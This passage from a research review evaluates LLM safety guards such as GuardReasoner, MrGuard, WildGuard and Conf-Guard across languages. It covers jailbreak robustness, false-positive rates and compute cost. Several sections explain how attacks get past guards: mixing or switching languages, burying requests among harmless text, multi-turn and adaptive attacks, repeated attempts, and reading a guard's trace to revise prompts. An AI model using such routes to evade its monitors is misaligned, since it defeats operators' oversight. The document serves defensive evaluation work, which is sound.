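The obvious next step is to extend Na's same-base comparison to several languages and include GRPO. Researchers could train four guards from one base model on the same examples, with and without traces, using SFT alone or SFT followed by GRPO. GRPO can train a guard that writes no trace by rewarding the correct label, although in many groups the outputs would all give the same label. Training all four guards on English alone, and again on English plus four other languages, would separate the effect of reasoning from that of multilingual data. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much the results depend on pretraining.

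The test languages should form tiers. If the training data includes Spanish, for example, the tiers could be Spanish, a close relative such as Italian, a well-resourced but unrelated language such as Korean, and low-resource languages such as Swahili and Amharic. Native speakers should write all the prompts, using local slang in the harmful ones and harmless local phrases that sound dangerous in the safe ones. According to the Stanford study, no existing multilingual safety benchmark is natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. Measuring agreement would require a smaller set of carefully checked translations, with a placebo version of each prompt like the one in LinguaGuardBench.

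For each language, the main result should be recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), such as 5%. Recall and FPR at a cut-off chosen on English are also worth reporting, since many operators will have no labelled Amharic data for choosing another. The test needs to be fairly large. If two guards disagree on 10% of harmful prompts, reliably detecting a three-point difference in recall takes nearly 900 harmful prompts per language, almost three times as many as MultiJail has.

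Comparing the benefit of reasoning between tiers shows whether it carries over. If the two kinds of guard perform equally well in English but the reasoning guard performs clearly better in Swahili and Amharic at the same false positive rate, reasoning carries over. If its lead disappears once both guards have trained on a few more languages, a developer could get the same benefit from translated examples with plain labels.

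## How robustness to jailbreak prompts is measured

A guard that recognizes a harmful request in Swahili may still miss it once someone disguises it. Researchers test for this in four main ways: they run the guard on a fixed set of attack prompts, compare its verdicts on the same prompts before and after some change, test it on conversations in which the harm builds up gradually, or let an attacker keep adjusting prompts to get past that guard. Results can differ greatly between these tests. When Wang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner, it missed fewer than 1% of the jailbreak prompts in one fixed set, but an attack that adapted over several turns succeeded 92% of the time.

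### Missed prompts and successful attacks

A guard's miss rate is the share of attack prompts that it labels safe. The attack success rate is the share that get past the guard and also draw a harmful answer from the model behind it. Wang and colleagues measured both for 13 guard set-ups and nine kinds of attack, on two older open models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. These are the results for guards that check the prompt, on 315 Bengali prompts from MultiJail:

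| Guard | Miss rate | Attack success, Llama-3 | Attack success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.4% | 25.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 4.4% | 25.4% |
| WildGuard | 79.7% | 4.4% | 18.7% |
| GuardReasoner | 34.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, missed all 315 Bengali prompts, but attacks on Llama-3 still succeeded only 4.4% of the time because Llama-3 rarely gave a harmful answer anyway. The success rate alone could therefore make Prompt Guard look effective. WildGuard blocked about 64 of the prompts, but the number of successful attacks on Llama-3 stayed at 14, so it apparently blocked only prompts that Llama-3 would have handled safely without it. GuardReasoner cut the number of successful attacks from 14 to 9 on Llama-3 and from 80 to 18 on Vicuna.

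Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's own failure rate gives the correct combined failure rate only if the guard and the model fail independently. For GuardReasoner and Vicuna, the product is 8.9%, but the measured rate is 5.7%. For Llama-3, the product is 1.5%, but the measured rate is 2.9%.

The miss rate is better for comparing guards because it doesn't depend on the model behind them. An operator also needs the attack success rate for their own model, which can change even if the guard doesn't. Some of Llama-3's answers may have been useless to an attacker because its Bengali was poor, so a model that writes better Bengali could be easier to attack behind the same guard.

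In Wang and colleagues' results, the miss rate of guards that check responses always equals the attack success rate, so every attack that the model itself refused counts as one the guard caught. GuardReasoner's average miss rate is 14.1% when it checks responses and 28.0% when it checks prompts, but the difference doesn't show that it judges responses better.

### One score for security, efficiency and usefulness

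Wang and colleagues also propose a framework that weighs security against efficiency and usefulness using five measures: attack success rate, miss rate, added delay, extra GPU memory and false positive rate. They rescale each measure so that the best guard gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then average the five.

When used to check prompts, GuardReasoner had the lowest average attack success rate on both models. On Llama-3 the rate was 13.5%, compared with 14.3% for WildGuard and 23.7% with no guard. On Vicuna it was 15.6%, compared with 18.5% for WildGuard and 64.9% with no guard. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to GuardReasoner's reasoning, although it also differs from WildGuard in its base model and training data.

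This set-up came last of the 13 in the combined ranking, and Prompt Guard came first despite missing about 60% of attack prompts, because delay and memory make up two fifths of the score. Without them, GuardReasoner checking responses would rise from eleventh place to first, and Prompt Guard would fall to about seventh. The framework is a useful checklist, but the ranking mostly reflects its equal weights. An operator would do better to decide how much delay and how many false alarms are acceptable, then pick the guard that misses the fewest attacks within those limits.

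### Fixed sets of attack prompts

Fixed sets are cheap and repeatable, and they give every guard the same input. They also make it easy to test one guard with and without reasoning. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, did this with their own 8B guard and with IBM's Granite Guardian, both of which can answer in either mode. They used ten public sets of attacks with about 18,000 prompts in total:

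| Guard | Reasoning | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard 8B | Off | 92% | 11% |
| AprielGuard 8B | On | 91% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Off | 81% | 12% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | On | 69% | 12% |

Reasoning made almost no difference to AprielGuard, and it lowered Granite Guardian's recall by 12 points without reducing false alarms. This is fairly strong evidence that writing a reasoning trace doesn't automatically help a classifier detect jailbreaks. However, each guard is a single model trained in both modes, so this isn't a full comparison of separate models trained from the same base with and without reasoning.

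Reasoning also made AprielGuard worse at detecting harmful passages hidden in long texts. Kasundra and colleagues built a test set of 282 documents and conversations of up to 32,000 tokens, some of which contained a harmful or manipulative passage. With reasoning, recall fell from 96% to 78% for harmful content and from 98% to 94% for attacks, while false alarms fell by only about one percentage point. Recall may have fallen because a short reasoning trace about a long document can leave out the relevant passage.

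Scores on jailbreak test sets depend on what counts as an attack. Kasundra and colleagues label harm and manipulation separately, so an attempt to override a chatbot's instructions counts as an attack even if its purpose is harmless. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard catches 85% of one set of jailbreaks collected online but has an F1 of 0.01 (out of 1) on another set, WildJailbreak. The low F1 probably comes from how the evaluation converted Qwen3Guard's categories into "attack" or "no attack". Wrong labels also distort scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a standard English benchmark labels many benign prompts as harmful, which makes a guard's miss rate look higher than it is.

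Fixed test sets also go out of date, and newer guards may have been built using the attacks in them. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a defence that relies on knowledge of past attacks. It stores about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attack strategies, and about 900 responses from jailbroken models. One agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, compares each incoming prompt with the stored prompts and then with the attack strategies. A second agent compares the protected model's response with the stored responses. If the second agent catches an attack that the first missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection of known jailbreaks.

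GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks on the open model ChatGLM3-6B and flagged 1.6% of benign prompts. Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0% of the attacks. GuardrailAgent caught every attack that used a standard role-play template. Against two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, it caught between 70% and 91%, depending on the method and the target model.

However, the prompt store includes examples made with some of the methods in the test, and several of the 30 papers introduced those methods. The headline figure therefore mostly measures how well GuardrailAgent recognizes known kinds of attack. Its ability to learn is more impressive. When Chang and colleagues started it with empty stores and let it learn only from its own feedback, its detection rate on prompts rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. Once a new attack has been used against the system,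 an operator could use the same method to respond within hours, without retraining anything.

### The same prompts before and after a change

A before-and-after test measures how much a particular disguise reduces a guard's performance. Yang and colleagues ran two such tests on MultiJail, which contains the same 315 requests in ten languages. In the first, a language model rewrote the prompts to mix English with one other language. In the second, they placed each request among harmless questions in Vietnamese. They describe Vietnamese as a lower-resource language, although it has far more text available than Swahili or Amharic.

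Because every MultiJail prompt counts as harmful here, a guard can't raise a false alarm and its precision is always 1. With recall R, the usual formula for F1 becomes:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), so R = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 92.37 therefore means a recall of 0.9237 / 1.0763, or about 86%, and an F1 of 8.65 means about 4.5%. The table gives the scores before and after each change:

| Guard | F1, mixed languages | Recall | F1, among harmless text | Recall |
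|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.22 to 96.68 | 97% to 94% | 96.50 to 92.37 | 93% to 86% |
| GuardReasoner | 95.35 to 92.95 | 91% to 87% | 85.09 to 78.78 | 74% to 65% |
| WildGuard | 95.17 to 81.83 | 91% to 69% | 62.79 to 45.57 | 46% to 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.68 to 77.12 | 68% to 63% | 77.08 to 8.65 | 63% to 4.5% |

Most of these recalls are approximate because they are converted from F1 scores averaged over several languages. If a guard has a recall of 100% in one language and 20% in another, its F1 scores are 100 and 33.3. Their average of 66.7 converts to a recall of 50%, but the true average recall is 60%. The converted figures are a little too low when a guard's recall varies a lot between languages.

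Converting F1 to recall also makes the losses easier to compare. Near the top of the scale, one point of F1 corresponds to nearly two points of recall, so MrGuard's 4.13-point fall in F1 on the second test means its recall fell by about seven points. The share of harmful requests it missed roughly doubled, from 7% to 14%. Llama Guard 3 did far worse, losing almost all its ability to detect these requests, even though it had coped fairly well with mixed languages. Resistance to one way of disguising requests therefore does not reliably predict resistance to another.

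All six guards in Yang and colleagues' comparison scored at least as high on mixed-language prompts as they did on average across the original prompts in each language. GuardReasoner, for example, scored 92.95 on the mixed prompts and 85.09 on the originals. Mixing leaves part of the request in English, which probably helps a guard trained on English. An attacker would have more success against GuardReasoner by translating the whole prompt than by mixing languages.

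Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes guards significantly more robust to such attacks. Their MultiJail results fit this, since the two reasoning guards, MrGuard and GuardReasoner, had the smallest losses on both tests. Their XSafety results, which are in an appendix, are less favourable. When XSafety requests were placed among harmless text, MrGuard's F1 fell by 12.36 points to 81.13, while GuardReasoner's fell by 7.42 points to 74.83. MrGuard still caught more of the harmful requests, but its recall fell about twice as much, from about 88% to 68%, compared with 70% to 60% for GuardReasoner. On XSafety prompts that mixed languages, WildGuard, which doesn't reason, matched GuardReasoner almost exactly (84.40 against 84.42).

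The greatest weakness of these tests is that they have no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. A guard that treated any mixture of languages as suspicious would also score very well, but it would block the many bilingual people who mix languages every day. An easy fix is to apply the same change to harmless requests and report how many the guard flags.

A before-and-after test also needs controls for ordinary rewording, like those Demirkiran and Ernstberger used. Translating the user's request into French changed 5.7% of TS-Guard's verdicts, but five of their six English rewordings changed slightly more, so the French result may not be an effect of language. MrGuard's loss of 1.54 points on mixed prompts could likewise come partly from the rewording.

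### Conversations with several turns

A guard that judges one message at a time has little to detect when an attacker spreads a request over several messages. Wang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner on a fixed set of 600 such attacks. When it checked prompts, it missed 74% of them, and attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 14.3% of the time, compared with 22.7% without a guard. When it checked responses instead, the attack success rate was 10.7%.

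*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) turns an existing guard into a monitor for whole conversations, with a statistical guarantee on how many attacks it stops. After each turn, the monitor calculates a safety score and ends the conversation if the score falls to a set threshold. The score can combine the guard's estimated probability of a jailbreak with a measure of how unusual the latest message is, based on its average distance from the five most similar messages in a collection of benign ones.

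To choose the threshold, an operator needs some malicious conversations with labels showing when each one turns harmful. Suppose there are n of them and the operator wants to stop at least a share γ of future attacks in time. Conf-Guard uses the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least γ(n + 1) of the n conversations in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, that means 55 of the 60. The guarantee is:

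P(the next attack is stopped in time) ≥ γ

This works because each attack has its own cut-off, the least strict threshold that would stop it. If the next attack comes from the same source as the other 60, it is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when all the attacks are ranked from easiest to hardest to stop. The chance that it is among the 55 easiest is therefore 55/61, or 90.2%. For a target of 95%, the operator needs at least 19 attack conversations, because with fewer, the only threshold that meets the target stops every conversation, including harmless ones.

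The guarantee covers missed attacks but not false alarms, so its practical value depends on the underlying guard. Zhang and colleagues measured how many attacks still succeed if the system may wrongly stop 5% of benign conversations:

| Attacker and chatbot | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| People, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4% (Qwen3Guard) | 19.8% |
| People, Gemini 2.5 Flash told to comply | 56.2% (Qwen3Guard) | 47.2% |
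| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.6% (HarmBench) | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 5.8% (WildGuard) | 3.8% |

Conf-Guard improves on the best classifier in three of these four cases. Attacks written by people succeed much more often than automated ones, even though the people wrote their messages for other chatbots and couldn't react to Gemini's replies. A test that uses only automated attacks may therefore make a guard look safer than it is.

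The guarantee also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It still holds if an attacker changes tactics within a conversation, because the mathematics treats each conversation as a single unit, but not if attackers as a group switch to a new method. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold with some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all. Switching to another language could also break the guarantee. An operator could set a separate threshold for each language, which might be practical because the method needs only a few dozen malicious conversations, but would still need people to write them in languages such as Amharic.

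### Attacks that adapt to the guard

When a guard blocks a prompt, real attackers usually change something and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks that adapt in this way got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in text that a model reads).

Three of Wang and colleagues' nine attacks adapt as they go. Their success rates on Llama-3 show that adapting isn't enough on its own:

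| Adaptive attack | No guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over rewritten prompts (TAP) | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Automated changes to known jailbreaks (LLM-Fuzzer) | 49% | 0% | 1% |
| Several agents planning over many turns (X-Teaming) | 91% | 96% | 92% |

When checking prompts, both guards nearly eliminated the first two attacks but had no measurable effect on the third. With 100 requests per attack, the differences in the last row are within the noise. X-Teaming alone accounts for about three quarters of GuardReasoner's average attack success rate on Llama-3, and the average over the other eight attacks is 3.7%. A guard's average therefore depends heavily on how many strong attacks the evaluators included.

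Robustness also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has a 14% chance of getting past a guard, which is roughly MrGuard's miss rate on harmful requests placed among harmless text, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.86^k, or 53% for five attempts and 78% for ten. Attempts on the same request aren't independent, since a guard that recognizes one version will often recognize the next, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula suggests. *WARD* (2026), which deals with guards for web-browsing agents, reports that attack success rates against existing guards rose substantially with the number of attempts.

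A defence can also do well in an adaptive test because the attack is weak. Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent by repeatedly rewording 1,440 jailbreak prompts until they no longer resembled those in its store of jailbreak prompts. Of the reworded prompts, 232 got past the store, 48 got past the whole prompt check, and 20 (1.4%) jailbroke the model. The original prompts had jailbroken it 4.9% of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording removed some of what made the prompts work. This is probably right, but a real attacker would notice and go back to the originals, so an adaptive attacker should never do worse than 4.9%. The rewording was designed only to get past the store, which is GuardrailAgent's first check. A stronger test would reward the attacker for getting a harmful answer out of the model.

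Small tests can also be misleading. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defence against prompt injection stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and did only modestly worse against an adaptive attacker. The most elaborate attacks, which coordinated several sources of text, succeeded in none of 30 scenarios, but with so few scenarios their true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

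### Would reasoning guards hold up in several languages?

No published test has subjected a reasoning guard to adaptive attacks in several languages. MrGuard's tests use disguises that aren't adjusted in response to its verdicts, and Wang and colleagues' only multilingual attack is a fixed set of Bengali prompts. Judging from the evidence so far, a good reasoning guard would probably force an attacker to make more attempts but wouldn't stop a determined one. X-Teaming defeats GuardReasoner even in English, where the guard is strongest, and an attacker who can also choose the language has more ways to get past it.

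Reasoning might still help a guard recognize the same request in different wordings, but Wang and colleagues warn that guards that generate explanations may be open to new attacks or make reasoning errors. If an operator shows users the trace, an attacker can read why the guard blocked a prompt and revise the prompt accordingly. The attacker's text may also influence the trace itself. When Wang and colleagues ran 203 ordinary prompt injections on guards based on language models, none of the guards abandoned its task, although they often failed to flag the injection. But *WARD* found that text written specifically to mislead guards greatly reduced the recall of existing ones. *WARD*'s result is probably the better guide to what a reasoning guard would face, because its attacks targeted guards, while the 203 injections were a fixed set.

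A proper test could compare a matched pair of guards, one with reasoning and one without, as in the same-base experiment proposed earlier, again at equal false positive rates. It would need about 400 natively written harmful requests in each of five languages, such as English, Spanish, Korean, Swahili and Amharic, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. That is enough to detect a ten-point difference between the guards fairly reliably. The protected model should be able to answer well in all five languages, because otherwise attacks that fail only because its Amharic is poor, for example, will be mistaken for attacks the guard stopped.

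An automated attacker would then get up to 100 attempts per request against each guard, starting afresh each time so that neither guard faces attacks designed for the other. The experiment needs four conditions:

1. The attacker sends the original request once, with no changes.
2. The attacker may reword the request but must stay in its original language.
3. The attacker may also switch or mix languages.
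4. The attacker may do all of this and can also read the reasoning guard's trace.

Native speakers should check, for a sample of the successful attacks, that the final prompt still asks for the same thing and that the answer is harmful. The researchers should also apply the attacker's most successful changes to the harmless requests, to see whether either guard resists attacks only by flagging everything unusual. A smaller group of human attackers should repeat part of the experiment, because people did much better than automated attackers in Zhang and colleagues' results.

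The main result would be the share of requests that get a harmful answer within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, along with the guard's own miss rate. If the reasoning guard has an advantage after one attempt but none after 100, reasoning only slows attackers down, which still helps an operator who bans users after repeated violations. If the advantage holds in English but disappears in Swahili and Amharic, the guard's robustness depends on the language, and the first thing to try would be more training data in those languages. An advantage that lasts through 100 attempts in all five languages would be much better evidence for reasoning than any robustness score published so far.

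## False alarms and running cost

An operator choosing a guard also has to consider how often it blocks harmless prompts and how much it costs to run. Most prompts sent to an ordinary chatbot are harmless, so even a small false positive rate (FPR) produces many false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a guard with an FPR of 5% will wrongly flag about 50 harmless prompts for every harmful one it receives. At an FPR of 1%, that number falls to about 10, and at 0.1% to about one.

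Commercial systems aim for very low false-alarm rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that classifiers Anthropic ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have refused 0.05% of queries. A guard that Chegini and colleagues trained on GuardReasoner's data flagged 15.3% of the safe texts in their tests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because test sets contain many more borderline texts than real traffic does, but an operator would still have to make such a guard much less strict.

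### Setting the cut-off

As with Llama Guard, the probabilities of the two possible verdicts provide a score:

score = P(Unsafe) / (P(Unsafe) + P(Safe))

By default, the guard flags any text that scores above 0.5. To get a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, an operator can run the guard on 1,000 prompts known to be safe, sort the scores, and set the cut-off just above the 11th highest, so that only ten safe prompts are flagged. Recall at 1% FPR is the share of harmful prompts that score above this cut-off.

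Chegini and colleagues used this kind of score to compare models with reasoning on and off. They took the score at the end of the trace when reasoning was on and straight after the prompt when it was off.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 30.6% using word probabilities but only 10.0% using stated confidence. With reasoning, the figures were 16.8% and 15.5%. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so many texts get the same score and the operator can't set the cut-off precisely. This is a problem for anyone whose guard runs behind an API that doesn't return probabilities.

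### Recall with and without reasoning

The safety tests covered nine models. Five were general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three were built to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1). The ninth was the Llama 3 8B model trained on GuardReasoner's data. Chegini and colleagues used nine of GuardReasoner's test sets, four for prompts and five for responses, and weighted the averages by size. These are the results for the trained guard:

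| Maximum FPR | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 1%, the guard without reasoning produces about 25 false alarms for each harmful prompt it catches. With reasoning, it produces about 72.

Reasoning raised this guard's accuracy at the default cut-off by nearly four points, and Chegini and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and recall at low false-positive rates. But the gain may mostly reflect where the default cut-off falls, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one cut-off, was higher without reasoning (0.884) than with it (0.855). On OpenAI's moderation test, switching reasoning off lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 66.6% but raised the AUC from 0.921 to 0.950, so a better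 cut-off would probably recover much of the lost accuracy.

### Why confident mistakes are costly

With reasoning on, most of the trained guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for many of the prompts it misclassified. More scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7 with reasoning off.

Suppose the reasoning guard checks 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful texts. At the default cut-off, it flags about 153 of the safe texts and 769 of the harmful ones, nearly all with scores close to 1. To allow only ten false alarms, the operator has to raise the cut-off until it excludes 143 of the 153 flagged safe texts. If flagged safe and harmful texts had the same distribution of scores, this cut-off would exclude the same proportion of the harmful ones, leaving about 50, or a recall of 5%. The measured recall is 13.8%, so the scores help slightly to separate harmful texts from safe ones among those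 flagged.

Na points out that recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing them towards 0 and 1 without changing their order would not lower recall. Recall falls when safe texts score as high as harmful ones or higher. On HarmBench, the reasoning guard caught 89.0% of harmful responses at the default cut-off but only 0.4% at an FPR of 5%, because most of the responses it flagged with the highest confidence were safe.

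### Exceptions, and combining the two modes

The other eight models were not trained as guards. In each cell of this table, the first number is with reasoning and the second is without. The last column averages the scores from both modes.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Recall at 1% FPR (%) | Recall, both modes combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8 / 54.5 | 3.5 / 21.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 31.9 |
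| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 / 79.4 | 30.4 / 32.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 36.1 | 33.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | not reported |
| K2-Think | 82.4 / 81.7 | 16.1 / 39.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 80.2 / 81.9 | 22.3 / 39.9 | not reported |

Reasoning lowered average recall in every model, but by only about two points in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. It also did not raise accuracy in Llama 3 8B or the distilled DeepSeek-R1. It did raise recall on some individual test sets. For example, K2-Think caught 40.9% of the unsafe prompts in the Aegis test with reasoning and 28.4% without.

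The clearest exception comes from the study's other task, checking answers against a source document. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers at the default cut-off, which left few confident mistakes to lower its recall at 1% FPR.

Averaging the two scores helps because the direct score can separate texts that get the same reasoning score. If a safe text scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.40 without, its average is about 0.70. A harmful text that scores 0.99 and 0.90 averages about 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.9 separates them. With Qwen2.5 32B, combining the modes recovered about three quarters of the recall lost to reasoning and gave the best accuracy of the three options, 82.2%. On CovidQA, the combination raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode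 alone.

Chegini and colleagues don't report a combined result for the trained guard, which had the largest loss of recall. Combining also saves no computation, since the model still has to write the trace. A remedy that takes less computation is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct answers still did better overall.

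### LeanGuard's recall and the estimate of 100 times less compute

Na found a similar difference between LeanGuard, the small single-pass encoder, and a reasoning guard. At 1% FPR, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guard's was 10.1%. The two guards have different base models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Chegini and colleagues kept the model fixed but didn't test a guard trained to answer directly. Na's two Llama models share a base, so measuring their recall at 1% FPR would provide that comparison.

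Na also estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less compute, using this formula:

cost of reasoning guard / cost of encoder ≳ (T + 1) × (size of reasoning guard / size of encoder)

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and size is the number of parameters. For a 100-token trace and models with 1.24 billion and 395 million parameters, the formula gives 101 × 3.1, or a little over 300. Na more cautiously calls this two orders of magnitude.

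Even 100 is probably too high for the compute ratio. The formula counts a full pass over the whole input for each generated token, but serving software normally stores its earlier calculations, so each new token takes about as much compute as one input token. For a 200-token prompt and a 100-token trace, the reasoning guard processes 300 tokens and the encoder 200. The ratio is then 1.5 × 3.1, or about 5.

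The larger figure is a better guide to delay. The reasoning guard has to generate its trace one token at a time, so it takes about 100 steps in a row where the encoder takes one. Na gives the example of a robot whose guard has to answer within a single control step, which leaves no time for a trace.

### Shorter traces and optional traces

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA found that their 8B guard model took an average of 0.019 seconds per text without reasoning on eight A100 GPUs. Full reasoning traces raised this by 171%, to about 0.051 seconds. These averages come from processing many texts at once, so an individual user would wait longer.

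Most of that extra time may be unnecessary. Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its traces to between one and ten sentences and trained a guard on each length. The original traces averaged about 300 tokens, and the one-sentence versions about 15. (ConsistentGuard's length reward, by comparison, favours traces of 512 tokens.)

| Guard | F1, standard tests | F1, custom policies | Added time |
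|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 | – |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 | 35% |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 | 171% |

One sentence of reasoning worked as well as a full trace on standard tests but kept only about a quarter of the benefit on custom policies. The loss was greatest on CoSA, where F1 fell from 0.882 to 0.837. Adding training conversations with rules about which topics are allowed raised the one-sentence guard's custom-policy score to 0.876, almost the same as the full-trace guard trained without them. Better training data can therefore replace some of the written reasoning.

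A guard can also learn to work with or without a reasoning trace, as NVIDIA's did after training on mixed data. A marker at the start of each prompt selects the mode. On standard tests it did equally well in both modes, but on custom policies it scored 0.868 with a trace and 0.855 without. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest skipping the trace while the policy stays the same and turning reasoning on when the policy changes.

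These results are a good answer to the objection about running cost, but they don't settle the question of false alarms, because Sreedhar and colleagues report F1 rather than recall at a low false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues found that confidence in false alarms rises during the trace, so a 15-token trace might raise it less than a 300-token one. Testing this would require only the verdict probabilities from guards that NVIDIA has already trained.

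An operator could also have the guard write a trace only for uncertain cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a cascade with two cut-offs. A classifier that uses little compute decides the cases that score above the upper cut-off or below the lower one, and passes the rest to a language model that uses more. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage system passed on about 5.5% of traffic. If a dual-mode guard wrote full traces for the same share of texts, NVIDIA's timings imply that it would take about 15% longer on average, instead of 171% longer.

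Some operators need traces for audits rather than accuracy. The hidden-reasoning version of ARBITER can reconstruct a written trace on request, so it doesn't have to generate one for every prompt. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89 between these reconstructions and ARBITER's own traces. However, a similar trace isn't necessarily a true account of how the guard reached its verdict.

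### One cut-off in many languages

All the recall results above come from English tests. Those from Chegini and colleagues also use a separate cut-off for each test set, whereas a deployed guard usually has one cut-off for all its traffic. The same cut-off can produce very different false positive rates in different languages, as the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model shows:

| Languages | False positive rate | Harmful prompts missed |
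|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

HaloGuard would block about two thirds of safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, three times the rate in English. Its developers set a separate cut-off for each harm label but not for each language. They attribute the false alarms to limited training data in these languages and recommend adding more harmless examples in Indic languages.

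An average can hide this kind of problem. Suppose an operator sets a cut-off for a 1% FPR using 900 safe English prompts and 100 safe Hindi ones. It allows ten false alarms, and if all ten are in Hindi, the FPR is 0% in English and 10% in Hindi. The alternative is a separate cut-off for each language:

cut-off for a language = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of safe prompts in that language

Here α is the target FPR, so for a 1% target, the cut-off is the score that 99% of that language's safe prompts don't exceed. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) compares this method with one shared cut-off for detectors of hidden marks in AI-generated text. Applying the method to a guard requires identifying each message's language, which is difficult when people mix languages. Attackers could also look for the language with the most lenient cut-off.

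Using a separate cut-off for each language can equalize false alarms, but it can't make a guard better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested this ability in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs and harmless ones that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. PolyGuard had an AUC of 0.87 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, where 0.5 is chance, even though its training covered both languages. At scores that low, no cut-off will give good results. PolyGuard is meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so the test is outside its intended use, but the cases weren't impossible, since native speakers did well on them.

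A low FPR can be misleading on its own. In the same study, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard flagged only 19.9% of the harmless cases in Hindi, its lowest rate in any language, but it also missed 77.1% of the hateful ones, compared with 8.6% in English.

For each language, an evaluation should therefore report:

1. Recall and FPR at the shared cut-off that the operator will actually use, with the number of prompts and a confidence interval for each.
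2. Recall at a fixed FPR such as 1%, using a cut-off set on separate safe prompts in that language.
3. The AUC, ideally alongside the accuracy of native speakers on the same prompts.
4. The average delay with and without a trace, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, highlights the best false positive rate only among guards with a recall of at least 50%. This rule is sensible because a guard that flags nothing has a perfect false positive rate.

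Chance alone produces a gap between the error rates in the best and worst languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a guard's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, the gap will average 9.2 points in a test with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. They recommend reporting the gap expected by chance next to the measured one, along with the error rate in the worst-served language. About 200 cases per language are enough to detect one language that is ten points worse than the rest, but detecting a five-point difference takes about 800.

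Checking a 1% false positive rate (FPR) takes more than a few hundred safe prompts. If a guard flags 5 of 500, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from 0.4% to 2.3%. If it flags 20 of 2,000, the interval runs from 0.6% to 1.5%. An operator with Amharic-speaking users can collect 2,000 Amharic prompts cheaply by sampling those users' messages at random. Nearly all of the messages will be harmless, so a native speaker needs to read only the 20 or so that the guard flags.
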